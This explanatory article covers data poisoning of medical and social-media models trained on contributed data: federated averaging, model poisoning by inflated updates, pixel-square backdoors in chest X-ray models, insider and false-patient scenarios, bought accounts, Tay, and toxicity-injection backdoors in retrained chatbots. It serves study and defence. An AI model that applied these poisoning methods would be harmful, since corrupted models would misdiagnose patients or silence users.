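# Data poisoning in medical and social-media AI trained on data from many contributors

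## How models learn from many contributors, and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the resulting machine-learning model behaves as an attacker wants. Outsiders can do this when the people who train a model do not produce the data themselves. This is usually the case for medical models and for the models that social-media companies use to moderate content. Both learn from records, labels and reports that hospitals, clinicians, patients, users and paid annotators supply. A contributor is any person, organisation or device whose data, labels, reports or updates enter training.

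Several hospitals want a model that flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. Each has images with radiologists' diagnoses, but none has enough of them. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers agree with the diagnoses. Training on data from more hospitals usually produces a better model. *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* (Sherpa.ai, 2025) divided a public collection of children's X-rays among simulated hospitals. Models from single hospitals reached an accuracy of 0.610, and the joint model reached 0.900. Sherpa.ai makes the platform it was testing, so the size of the gain deserves some caution, but the result still shows why hospitals would want to collaborate.

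The second case is a toxicity classifier, a model that scores posts for insults, threats and hate speech. The platform trains it on users' posts, with labels from annotators and from users who press the "report" button. *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity* (Majchrzak, 2025) reviewed the datasets researchers have used for such classifiers and found content in 32 languages, on subjects such as elections and crises. Few moderation teams could check labels in all those languages.

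Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory. The US standards institute NIST (2025) lists Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and lasted less than a day, and mass emails sent to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. NIST judges poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. A contributor's control depends first on how the trainer combines the contributions.

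### Pooled datasets and federated learning

In a pooled dataset, contributors send their data to one place before training starts. The trainer can open every record, compare it with the others and delete it, but might not do so. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that the demand for data pushes practitioners to automate and outsource data curation.

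Hospitals often cannot send X-rays elsewhere, for legal reasons or because patients' confidentiality is at stake. Federated learning is the alternative. Contributors keep their data and send only model updates to a server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google for mobile phones. Each participant, whether a phone or a hospital, is a client. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round of training as follows:

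1. The server selects the clients that will take part.
2. These clients download the current model and a training program.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data.
4. The server collects the clients' updates and combines them.
5. The server changes the shared model accordingly, and the next round begins.

The formula that the server uses in step 4 is the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues proposed a weighted average, in which a client counts in proportion to the amount of data it holds:

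$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the set of parameters that client $k$ returns after its local training in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples at that client, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the $K$ clients in the round. The result, $w_{t+1}$, is the new shared model.

Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 X-rays take part in a round of training, and one of the model's parameters starts the round at 0.50.

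| Hospital | X-rays | Weight | Value after local training | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| New shared value | | | | 0.57 |

A real network repeats this calculation for millions of parameters. The server receives the three returned values but no X-rays. The values show that hospital C is far from the other two, but not why. C may treat mostly infants, own an old scanner, or have false diagnoses in its files. If the hospitals also use secure aggregation, cryptography that reveals only the combined result to the server, C's 0.90 is hidden too.

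Plain averaging is still the normal choice. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 federated-learning platforms from industry and universities. All 14 offered plain averaging, but only three listed a robust rule, meant to limit the effect of outlying updates.

The three hospitals are an example of cross-silo learning, Avent and colleagues' term for federated learning among organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. The server can identify each organisation, and each can take part in every round. Cross-device learning runs on phones and other personal devices, up to ten billion in principle, of which the server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round. A given phone will probably take part only once, and the server keeps no identifier for it. Google trains parts of its Gboard keyboard this way. A dishonest phone has much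 less influence on the model than a dishonest hospital would. Hospital C supplies a tenth of the average in every round, while one phone among 5,000 with equal amounts of data supplies 0.02% of it, probably only once.

### Altering the data or altering the update

A dishonest contributor to a pooled dataset can tamper only with the images, posts and labels it submits. A federated client can also tamper with the part of the training that it carries out.

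If someone at hospital C changes the diagnoses on a few hundred X-rays, that is data poisoning. The training software runs as intended, but it computes C's update from false diagnoses. The same person could instead leave the X-rays alone and overwrite the update on its way to the server, which is called model poisoning. If C sends 4.90 instead of 0.90, the new shared value becomes 0.97 instead of 0.57. C's weight of 0.1 fixes its share of the average, but the formula doesn't limit the number C can send.

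Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning, since false data always produces an altered update. They conjecture that model poisoning is stronger, but they knew of no formal proof. They also point out that many more clients may be able to poison data than to poison updates. Someone with access to the records can change a diagnosis, but would need control over the client's software to change an update.

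### Untargeted poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

Some attackers want to lower a model's accuracy in general. This is untargeted poisoning, which NIST calls an "availability" attack and *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) calls an "indiscriminate" one. A contributor who swaps the labels "pneumonia" and "normal" on thousands of X-rays makes the model less accurate for patients at every hospital that uses it. On a social network, a group of accounts could report ordinary posts at random until the classifier removes so many harmless ones that the platform has to switch it off. NIST describes a similar attack in which researchers added long runs of words from legitimate email to the spam used to train a filter, which then began to block legitimate email.

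Targeted poisoning causes errors on particular inputs, or on one group of inputs, without affecting the rest. An insider might label X-rays showing tuberculosis as "normal" when the patient is under 20. The model then tends to miss the disease in young patients but reads everyone else's images correctly. In moderation, coordinated accounts might report every post in favour of one election candidate as hateful, so that the classifier learns to suppress that candidate's supporters. Once trained, the model makes these errors on unmodified X-rays and posts, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything more.

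A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model err whenever an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. The model handles other inputs normally. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) trained a backdoor into a chest X-ray model, using a small square of black pixels as the trigger. The model gave any X-ray with the square the diagnosis they had chosen. For moderation, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) describes a similar experiment on comments from a public toxicity dataset, with a piece of text as the trigger. Unlike the two other attacks, a backdoor is normally useless until someone adds the trigger to an input to the finished model.

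The boundary between a backdoor and targeted poisoning is blurry. Avent and colleagues use the two terms as synonyms, and one of their examples, a model that has learned to classify all green cars as birds, falls in between. The green paint works as a trigger, but nobody had to add it to the picture. The equivalent in radiology would be the lettering that one hospital's machine prints in the corner of its images.

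### Errors, bias and evasion

A tired radiologist who overlooks a shadow on the lung and an annotator who takes a sarcastic remark literally both put false labels into the training data. Neither is poisoning it, because neither means to change the model. Avent and colleagues class noisy labels with software bugs, as non-malicious failures. *Optimus* (2025), which concerns chatbots, uses the term more loosely and counts it as "incidental" poisoning when a developer collects training conversations from a forum known for its toxicity. The harm to the model may be the same, but intent still matters for the defence because an attacker, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can choose which labels to falsify and can change tactics after learning what the trainer checks for.

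Biased sampling is a separate problem that can occur even when every record is correct. Chen and colleagues point out that large hospitals have more data and misdiagnose less often than small ones, and that patients choose a hospital according to their disease. A model that learns mainly from a specialist lung clinic will predict lung disease too often. Social-media data also varies from user to user. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets that researchers often divide by author, the texts are short and noisy and the balance of labels differs considerably between authors. Honest differences like these are called heterogeneity, and they are why hospital C's 0.90 proves nothing by itself.

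Finally, evasion takes place after training. The attacker alters an input without changing the model, and needs no influence over the training data. NIST cites the identity-checking service ID.me, which found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some with masks and others with deepfakes or pictures of other people.

In content moderation, poisoning can be harder to distinguish from evasion. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) describes a campaign in which users replaced slurs with the names of technology companies, and presents it as a poisoning attack. At first the campaign is evasion, because a filter that has already been trained lets the coded insults through. It becomes poisoning if the platform later trains on those posts, either labeling them "harmless" or causing the filter to treat the company names as slurs, and if the users intended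 that result.

### Why one measure of success is not enough

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the answer the attacker chose. *SoK* (2023), a comparison of triggers for image classifiers, reports the attack success rate alongside the drop in clean accuracy, which is the difference in accuracy between a poisoned and an unpoisoned model on the same held-out data.

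Testing accuracy only on clean images will miss a backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) makes this point about healthcare imaging. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested poisoning on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. False labels visibly lowered accuracy. Backdoors succeeded on 97% to 100% of images with the trigger, while accuracy on clean images moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points for the digits and fell by at most 3.3 points for the clothing. Untargeted poisoning is easier to notice, and NIST expects routine performance monitoring to reveal it in most cases.

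The attack success rate misleads in the opposite direction, because a broken model can score high. A toxicity classifier that calls every comment harmless, including those with the trigger, has an attack success rate of 100%, but it is so obviously broken that the platform would withdraw it at once. Chen and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they simulated federated learning with 100 clients. On the Purchase100 dataset, one backdoor attack reached a high success rate at a certain proportion of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on normal inputs collapsed at the same proportion. Success rates also swung widely from round to round. The researchers therefore recommend averaging the success rate over the last tenth of the rounds and reporting its variation and the accuracy on normal inputs next to it.

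The chest X-ray study by Nwadike and colleagues measured both performance on clean images and attack success, and included an unpoisoned model as a control. It used 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 diseases. The measure of performance on clean images was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to ranking every sick patient above every healthy one. With a trigger of three by three pixels, the backdoored model scored 0.851 and the unpoisoned model 0.846, so a hospital that tested both on clean images would have had no reason to prefer one. The attack success rate was 0.999 when success was defined as a confidence of at least 0.6 in the attacker's diagnosis.

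The unpoisoned model, however, scored 0.574 on the same measure. It had never learned the trigger, yet it wrongly gave the attacker's diagnosis to more than half of the images. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, its score fell to 0.268, compared with 0.998 for the backdoored model. These are the highest values reached during training, and they varied a good deal between runs, but they show that an attack success rate means little without the same figure for a clean model. The experiment also favored the attacker because 40% of the training images carried the trigger, far more than most single contributors could supply.

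Nwadike and colleagues also mixed triggered and clean images in the test set and scored the answers against the true diagnoses. The AUROC stayed at about 0.85 when one image in a thousand was triggered, but fell to 0.761 when one in ten was. A hospital that keeps measuring overall performance after the model is in use would therefore see almost no sign of a backdoor that an attacker uses rarely.

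In the moderation experiment, *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* reports success rates of 92.4% to 95.0% for a short trigger, depending on its position in the comment. The area under the curve was about 95%.

Targeted poisoning needs a separate measure because it has no trigger. If patients under 20 make up 1% of the test set, a model that misreads every one of their X-rays loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy. Only the error rate within that group would reveal the attack, and evaluators would have to think of checking that group.

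## Who contributes data to medical AI

A hospital can't work out which patients a poisoned model might fail unless it knows who could have changed the training data. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) trace medical training data to hundreds of collection points, including hospitals, outpatient clinics, pathology laboratories and monitoring devices in patients' homes. Through their ordinary jobs, many people at these places have write access, meaning they can add or change training data.

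### From patient to training set

When a patient has a chest X-ray, a technician positions them, takes the image and checks their name and age. The machine saves the image and these details in one file, which goes to the hospital's image archive, the Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS). A radiologist opens the file there and writes a report. The technician controls the image and the details attached to it, and the radiologist supplies the diagnosis that may later become a training label. Similarly, laboratory staff prepare and scan tissue samples, and a pathologist makes the diagnosis.

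Months or years later, a research team decides to train a model. A research coordinator selects the patients, and a data analyst exports their images from the archive, removes the names and matches each image with its report. The technician affected one image at a time, but the analyst has access to the whole collection and could change thousands of labels at once.

The people who write the reports may also change during the period the export covers. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (2026) used X-rays from an emergency department where trainee radiologists wrote most of the reports until February 2024. Board-certified radiologists took over in March 2024, during a nationwide strike by medical trainees. An analyst who didn't know about the strike might mistake a sudden change in the reports for a technical fault or tampering.

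Some medical AI models need training data with more detailed labels than a diagnosis. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes FeTS, a federation of hospitals that trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Every training scan needed outlines of three regions of the tumour. The organisers gave the hospitals software that converted the scans to a common format, removed everything except the brain, and offered first outlines from three existing models. Neuroradiologists then had to correct and approve these outlines. All three models had been trained on the same public collection of scans, BraTS, so a mistake they shared could appear in the first outlines at many hospitals, and each hospital's neuroradiologists had to notice it.

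The man is the first contributor to the record of his visit, which begins with what he tells the doctor about his cough. The doctor types a note, or an AI note-taking tool, often called an AI scribe, drafts one from the conversation. Fred Hutch (2026), a cancer centre in Seattle, lists a 2025 pilot of one such tool, Abridge, among its projects. A coder then reads the note and assigns the standard diagnosis codes that the hospital uses for billing. Researchers often use these codes as labels because they are easier to process than free text.

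Many details are never recorded as codes. The stage of a cancer, for example, is often only in a doctor's note or a pathology report, and someone has to find it there. TechTarget's *From 100 hours to 10* reports that the Wilmot Cancer Institute in Rochester, New York, used to spend about 100 hours a year going through patients' charts for a quality certificate. After it joined CancerLinQ, a data network owned by the company ConcertAI, the work took 10 hours or less. ConcertAI says CancerLinQ collects data every week from more than 900 sites of care and processes it with AI.

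Truveta, another health-data company, used a language model to extract cancer stages from more than 2 million notes (Truveta, 2026). The model produced 2.7 million records on over 217,000 patients, which Truveta can combine with other data and provide to researchers. The company reports high precision, though it is describing its own product. Unlike one clerk's misreadings, a fault in the model, or a deliberate change to it, could affect records across the whole collection, and researchers would receive the affected records as ordinary data.

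Compilers of public datasets take images that others have released, add labels and publish the result, without needing access to a hospital. *Enhancing the REMBRANDT MRI collection with expert segmentation labels* added labels to brain scans from a public collection, and those labels later became part of FeTS. A hospital that joins a federation therefore relies on the other hospitals and on anyone who labeled the public data those hospitals use.

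### How hospitals join a federation

Hospitals have run federated projects of very different sizes. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that predicts how much oxygen a patient will need one and three days after arriving at the emergency department. The Cancer AI Alliance brings together four US cancer centres, and its first eight projects use data from more than 1 million patients, according to *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* in Becker's Hospital Review. FeTS had the most sites of the three. The University of Pennsylvania leads it, according to *OpenFL*, a paper on the federation's software.

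| Federation | Coordinator | Sites | Patients or cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeTS | University of Pennsylvania | 71 | 6,314 |
| EXAM | NVIDIA, a chip maker | 20 | 16,148 |
| Cancer AI Alliance | Fred Hutch | 4 | more than 1 million |

Of the 71 sites counted in FeTS, 49 were hospitals that trained the model on their own data. Another 16 count only because their scans were in the public BraTS collection, which the organisers added as one extra client. The remaining six hospitals supplied scans for testing.

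To join, a hospital needed suitable scans and the approval of its institutional review board, the committee that checks research on patients. The board considers whether the hospital may use its patients' data, but does not normally check thousands of tumour outlines. The organisers relied on personal communication to establish that each site was genuine, and on encrypted connections and protected hardware during training. In much of the security review, the hospitals checked the organisers. The hospitals' security officers interviewed the organisers, and the officers' teams could read the platform's source code. Pati and colleagues call the participants a network of trusted sites, although they list poisoned updates among the threats that federated learning leaves open.

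One hospital, Site 48, had faulty outlines among its 46 cases. During training, the organisers could spot only faults that clearly lowered the score across the whole federation, and Site 48's did not. They found the problem after training, when they looked for hospitals where the shared model scored unusually badly. A small sample of scans that Site 48 shared contained similar errors. The errors did not seem to harm the shared model, and Pati and colleagues suspect this was because Site 48 was so small, with less than 1% of the cases at the 49 hospitals. Nobody knows how much better the model would have been without the faulty outlines.

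Site 48's errors were discovered because they affected its average score. Targeted poisoning of a few patients' outlines would hardly have changed that average. The organisers were also checking scores by hand, and later recommended automatic alerts for low scores.

Adding hospitals did not always improve the model. An earlier version of the FeTS model, trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites, was already much better than the public model the federation had started with. The final version used more than twice as many cases but was not significantly better than the earlier one on scans from hospitals outside the training group. The organisers had let many more people influence the model without a measurable gain on that test. They might still have wanted the extra hospitals, because a test on a few hundred scans cannot show how the model performs on every kind of patient.

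In EXAM, the largest site had 2,994 cases and the smallest had 24, according to the paper's supplement, and three of the 20 sites held more than half of all cases. Six sites contributed only patients who had tested positive for the virus, which could look like tampering but may reflect ordinary differences between hospitals. As in the pneumonia simulation, joint training helped, raising the average AUROC for the 24-hour prediction on the sites' own patients from 0.795 to 0.920.

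EXAM's labels were also harder to dispute than the outline of a tumour. They recorded the most intensive treatment a patient received, from 0 for breathing ordinary air to 0.75 for a mechanical ventilator, with 1 for a patient who died. A hospital can check such a label against its other records. An analyst could still change the label in the exported copy, and the hospital would catch the change only if somebody compared that copy with the records.

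The Cancer AI Alliance has four member centres, so each supplies a quarter of the data on average. A fault like Site 48's could do much more damage there if it occurred throughout one centre's records. But four centres can check on one another more easily than 49 can. Fred Hutch coordinates the centres, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024). Fred Hutch says one project will train a model to find patients whose cancer is likely to damage their bones. Each centre will remove patients' identities from its records, train the model on about 70% of them and test it on the rest. Review boards approve the research protocols. Dana-Farber, another member, lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the technology companies that provide money and technical support.

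Casaletto, Bernier and colleagues (2023) give general legal and technical advice for federated data-sharing networks in *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing*. They call a member that decides who may join an "institutional data steward". Before admitting an organisation, the network can check that it has a genuine scientific or clinical purpose and trained staff. A contract can then bind the new member to the network's policies and forbid anything that might identify patients. Under EU law, organisations that jointly decide how to use personal data must also agree on who is responsible for what. Some networks have no permanent central authority. In "swarm learning", members take turns as the server, and a program on a blockchain admits new members.

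These admission checks and contract terms mainly protect patients' privacy. A hospital could meet all of them and still train the shared model on false diagnoses. A contract would have to cover label accuracy separately, for example by requiring each hospital to record who made the labels and have a second specialist check a sample.

Most published medical studies of federated learning have not brought hospitals into a real network. *Federated learning in cancer imaging* reviewed 68 studies and found that only six (8.8%) used a real distributed network, while half artificially divided existing datasets. The proportion was higher in heart disease, where *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* (2026) found that nine of 22 studies used real data from several sites and eight relied mainly on simulation.

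These numbers describe how researchers trained the models, not how many doctors use them. The share in clinical use is probably smaller, because a model trained on a real network still has to pass clinical tests and often needs regulatory approval. The hospitals in EXAM received the finished model to validate it further before either step. In March 2026 the Cancer AI Alliance was still running pilot projects. FeTS is now an open-source tool with ready-made models for outlining tumours and software for further federated training, according to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry* (2026).

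### The insider

Abtahi and colleagues expect an attack to come from someone who already handles the data at work, such as a radiology technician, a pathology staff member, someone who documents care in electronic health records, a clinical data analyst or a research coordinator. These insiders can add false examples during routine work and know roughly what type of model the hospital uses. They cannot see the model's code, access the computers that train it or change the system once it is in use, and they can alter only the records their job gives them access to.

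An insider might want to harm a particular group of patients for ideological or other reasons. Others might want to sabotage their own hospital's AI, damage a rival health system, or profit from the clinical and financial decisions a poisoned model would influence. For federated learning, Abtahi and colleagues assume that one hospital among many honest ones is compromised and can carry out both data poisoning and model poisoning.

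Insiders differ more than the threat model assumes. A technician can spoil an image but would need access to the radiologist's report to falsify the diagnosis, while an analyst with the export file can change both. The rule that insiders cannot interfere with the finished system also fits analysts better than technicians. An analyst may never handle a new patient's X-ray, but a technician takes diagnostic X-rays every day, including those the finished system will read, and could place an object in the picture without touching any software.

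Abtahi and colleagues apply their assumptions in eight scenarios. In one, a hospital regularly retrains a pneumonia detector on new X-rays from its archive. An insider adds a few hundred altered images, and the detector starts to miss pneumonia in certain groups of patients. The scenario relies on the paper's claim that 100 to 500 altered examples are enough, however large the dataset is. Doctors might not suspect an attack, because some groups already receive worse care and the errors would look like part of that disparity. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that discovery would take 6 to 12 months.

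In another scenario, several hundred people make ordinary appointments over a year or more and give doctors invented medical histories. This requires no hospital employee and no computer break-in. AI scribes record the histories accurately, so the hospital's genuine notes contain false information. Any model the hospital later trains on its records, possibly including the scribe itself, can learn from that information. Abtahi and colleagues think the hospital might take more than a year to discover the attack, or might never discover it.

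Abtahi and colleagues put the cost of the false-patient scenario at $20,000 to $200,000, which covers payments of $100 to $400 to each recruit. The main difficulty would be recruiting hundreds of people without one of them telling somebody. Abtahi and colleagues give the scenario a low confidence rating and note that it has no precedent. They give the pneumonia scenario a medium rating, which means that studies in related fields support it.

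Abtahi and colleagues state that all eight scenarios are hypothetical and that the detection times come from expert judgement. The times differ between sections of the paper, from a common delay of 6 to 12 months in the abstract to 6 to 24 months in the results and often 12 to 24 months or more in the conclusion. The paper cites SolarWinds as a real precedent. In that attack, which did not involve training data, attackers tampered with a company's software before it reached thousands of customers.

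In Karolinska Institutet's interview *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said that the paper does not suggest such attacks are happening in health care now. The paper's scenarios are useful for finding weak points in a hospital's data handling, but they don't show how often anyone exploits them. If an attack can go unnoticed for years, the lack of a documented case in the paper doesn't prove that nobody has tried.

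### The COVID-19 image collections

Bad medical data can spread widely without an attacker. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers rushed to build models that could recognise the disease on chest X-rays and CT scans, and many used image collections that others had put online. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* describes two later reviews. Roberts and colleagues (2021) examined 62 studies and judged none of the models suitable for clinical use. Garcia and colleagues looked at more than a hundred datasets of chest X-rays. Only nine met the criteria for a proper assessment of bias, and those nine did not include the most popular datasets, which researchers had used in over two hundred peer-reviewed articles.

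*The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients* lists some of the faults that Roberts and colleagues described: datasets that were too small or too mixed, badly combined data, and too little testing of models. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a more specific fault. Many teams had taken all their images of infected patients from one source and all their images of uninfected patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as how their machines produced images, separated the two groups perfectly. A model could score well on such data by recognising where an X-ray came from, and then fail at a hospital that treated both kinds of patient.

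A patient's position can mislead a model in the same way. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) explains that severely ill patients usually have their X-ray taken lying down, with the beam passing from front to back. Healthier patients stand, and the beam passes from back to front. A model may learn to predict severe disease from the beam's direction. A radiologist checking the labels one by one would find nothing wrong, but a medical imaging specialist on the team might have foreseen the problem.

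The people who compiled these collections were trying to help. A researcher who downloads a file of X-rays often has no record of which hospital took each image, who made the diagnosis or what happened to the file afterward. Someone who deliberately altered a popular collection could have reached the same research teams the same way. The reviewers identified the flawed datasets only months later, after other researchers had used them to train and publish models.

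## Who contributes data to social-media and moderation models

Social-media platforms take posts, reports and ratings from strangers and may know only their email addresses and phone numbers, whereas hospitals employ most of the people who could tamper with their data. An outsider can add to a platform's data by opening an account. The account's influence depends on what the platform does with its contributions before training.

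### From a post to a training label

A toxicity classifier can learn from a comment only once the comment has a label, and several people may supply one. Suppose a user posts an insulting comment about a politician. Another user reports it, and a moderator, an employee or contractor who applies the platform's rules, removes it. The author appeals, and a second moderator restores it. Months later, a paid annotator labels it as part of a sample. The platform's engineers then have to decide which of these labels to train on.

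If developers of a moderation model treat every reported comment as toxic, anyone who reports a comment labels it for training. If they train on moderators' decisions instead, a report only draws a moderator's attention, and a false report has to mislead the moderator to affect the label. An appeal also changes a label only if a moderator agrees. Appeals come mostly from people whose posts the platform removed, so they correct wrongful removals more often than insults that the classifier missed.

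Annotators and moderators are insiders who write labels directly. An outsider who wanted to falsify those labels would have to get hired or bribe one of them. A platform can check labels by showing the same comment to several annotators, but honest annotators often disagree about what counts as an insult, so a single false label does not stand out.

The table adds three other contributions: ratings of fact-checking notes on X, conversations with chatbots, and model updates from phones.

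| Contribution | Who can make it | What access costs | How it becomes a training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Anyone with an account | From a few cents | Only when someone labels the post |
| User reports | Anyone with an account | From a few cents | Directly, or through a moderator |
| Appeals | Mostly users whose posts the platform removed | An account and a removed post | Through a second moderator |
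| Ratings of notes | X users admitted as raters | About $3 a month, after a six-month wait | Directly |
| Paid annotation | People the platform or a contractor hires | Getting the job | Directly, often after comparison with other annotators |
| Moderators' decisions | Employees and contractors | Getting the job | Directly, if the platform trains on past decisions |
| Chat logs | Anyone who talks to the chatbot | Often nothing | Directly, if the developer trains on users' replies |
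| Updates from phones | Anyone with the app | A phone | The update changes the model without passing through a shared set of labels |

Sellers will get a new account past a platform's text-message check for a worldwide average of about $0.10 on X or Instagram and $0.11 on TikTok, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). In the year to July 2025, passing the check cost an average of $0.26 with a US number but $4.93 with a Japanese one, because of Japan's SIM prices and photo ID rules. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

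Platforms delete many fake accounts only after they have been used. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, working at a NATO research centre in Riga, bought likes, comments and other engagement for their own posts in autumn 2025 and traced it to 30,011 accounts. Five weeks after the purchase, X had removed 82% of the accounts on its platform, Facebook 39% and TikTok 4%. The remaining accounts could presumably report posts as well as like them, but the researchers did not test whether bought reports change a classifier.

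Platforms can also mistake organised activity for popularity. The Integrity Institute points out that such activity often resembles the sudden growth platforms hope for, and that it raises the engagement figures many of them use to measure success.

### Tay and Gmail

Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users who exploited a vulnerability.

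Microsoft's chatbot Tay may have been a case of data poisoning, as NIST classifies it, but it is unclear whether Tay learned its offensive tweets from users. PCWorld reported that Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised for the tweets but did not explain how the attack worked, so Microsoft's explanation did not establish that retraining caused them. Many people believed that users had typed "repeat after me" followed by an insult, and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Repeating a phrase on command requires no training, so if Tay had this function, it would have produced insults on request as soon as it launched.

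Gmail's spam filter is a better documented target. Users can correct it by marking a message as "not spam". Bursztein (2018), an anti-abuse researcher at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam", hoping the filter would learn to let similar ones through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

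Bursztein does not give the number of false reports or say that the filter became worse. He advises developers to limit how many training examples each user can contribute, which suggests that Google trained on such reports, but he does not say whether it trained a new version of the filter on the reports from these four attempts.

Such an attack could work in principle. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1% of the training messages could make another spam filter, SpamBayes, useless. Gmail has far more users than a single office's filter, so 1% of its training data would be far more messages.

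Attackers can also abuse feedback to punish someone. Bursztein describes how users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to push it down the app stores' rankings. He does not mention a model trained on those ratings, and an app would fall in a ranking based on average ratings without any machine learning.

### Chatbots that learn from their users

The uncertainty about Tay prompted a controlled experiment. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) studied chatbots whose developers periodically retrain them on recent conversations. Developers normally train the next version to imitate the users' replies and leave out the chatbot's own, so that it does not reinforce its mistakes.

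In the experiment, some of the users were programs that the researchers had built to produce toxic messages. These programs controlled only their own side of the conversation and had no access to the training itself. Honest users supplied the other conversations. The researchers tried this on two chatbots, DD-BART and BlenderBot. One attack was untargeted, meant to make the retrained chatbot insult people in reply to all sorts of messages. The other was a backdoor triggered by a phrase.

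Both chatbots could learn toxic behaviour this way. Messages that a language model wrote to fit the conversation worked better than insults picked at random from an existing dataset. Backdoors were harder to establish in the chatbots than in classifiers. Chatbots also trained on conversations chosen for traits such as empathy resisted the attacks better.

The researchers also tested toxicity filters, which a developer can use to clean the training data, guide the training or block replies. Attackers who adapted their wording to the filters considerably weakened these defences. The researchers assumed that the defender already knew what kind of toxic language to expect, so the filters would probably protect a developer without that knowledge even less.

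Weeks and colleagues named ChatGPT and the companion app Replika as products whose developers said they trained on users' conversations. The experiment used two chatbots far smaller than today's, so it cannot show how many malicious users it would take to poison a current model. Later work moved towards defence, including *Optimus* (2025), which dealt with training chatbots on conversations, some of which may be toxic. By 2026, X was training a language model on users' ratings in its fact-checking system.

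### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes lets users of X add short corrections to misleading posts. It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and Google have since introduced similar systems. Contributors propose notes and rate each other's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). To become a rater, a user needs a phone number from a trusted carrier and an account at least six months old.

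X doesn't simply count the ratings, since the larger political camp would then win every time. It looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula with which X's scoring model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating on the whole platform, and $i_u$ measures how generously the user rates. The model uses the user's earlier ratings to estimate $f_u$, the user's position on a single scale. In practice, this scale usually corresponds to political orientation. The note has a position on the same scale, $f_n$. If the user and the note are on the same side, the product $f_u f_n$ is positive and the model predicts a better rating. Support that the other terms don't explain goes into $i_n$, the note's helpfulness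 score. A note normally needs a score above 0.40 before X shows it to everyone.

The model finds these values by making the following sum, taken over all ratings, as small as possible:

$$\sum \left[ (r_{un} - \hat{r}_{un})^2 + \lambda_i(\mu^2 + i_u^2 + i_n^2) + \lambda_f(f_u^2 + f_n^2) \right]$$

The first term is the squared difference between the real rating and the prediction. The other terms penalize large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets $\lambda_i$ at 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ at 0.03. A high helpfulness score therefore carries five times the penalty of an equally extreme political position, so if shared politics can explain why people like a note, the model attributes most of their approval to politics rather than to the note's helpfulness.

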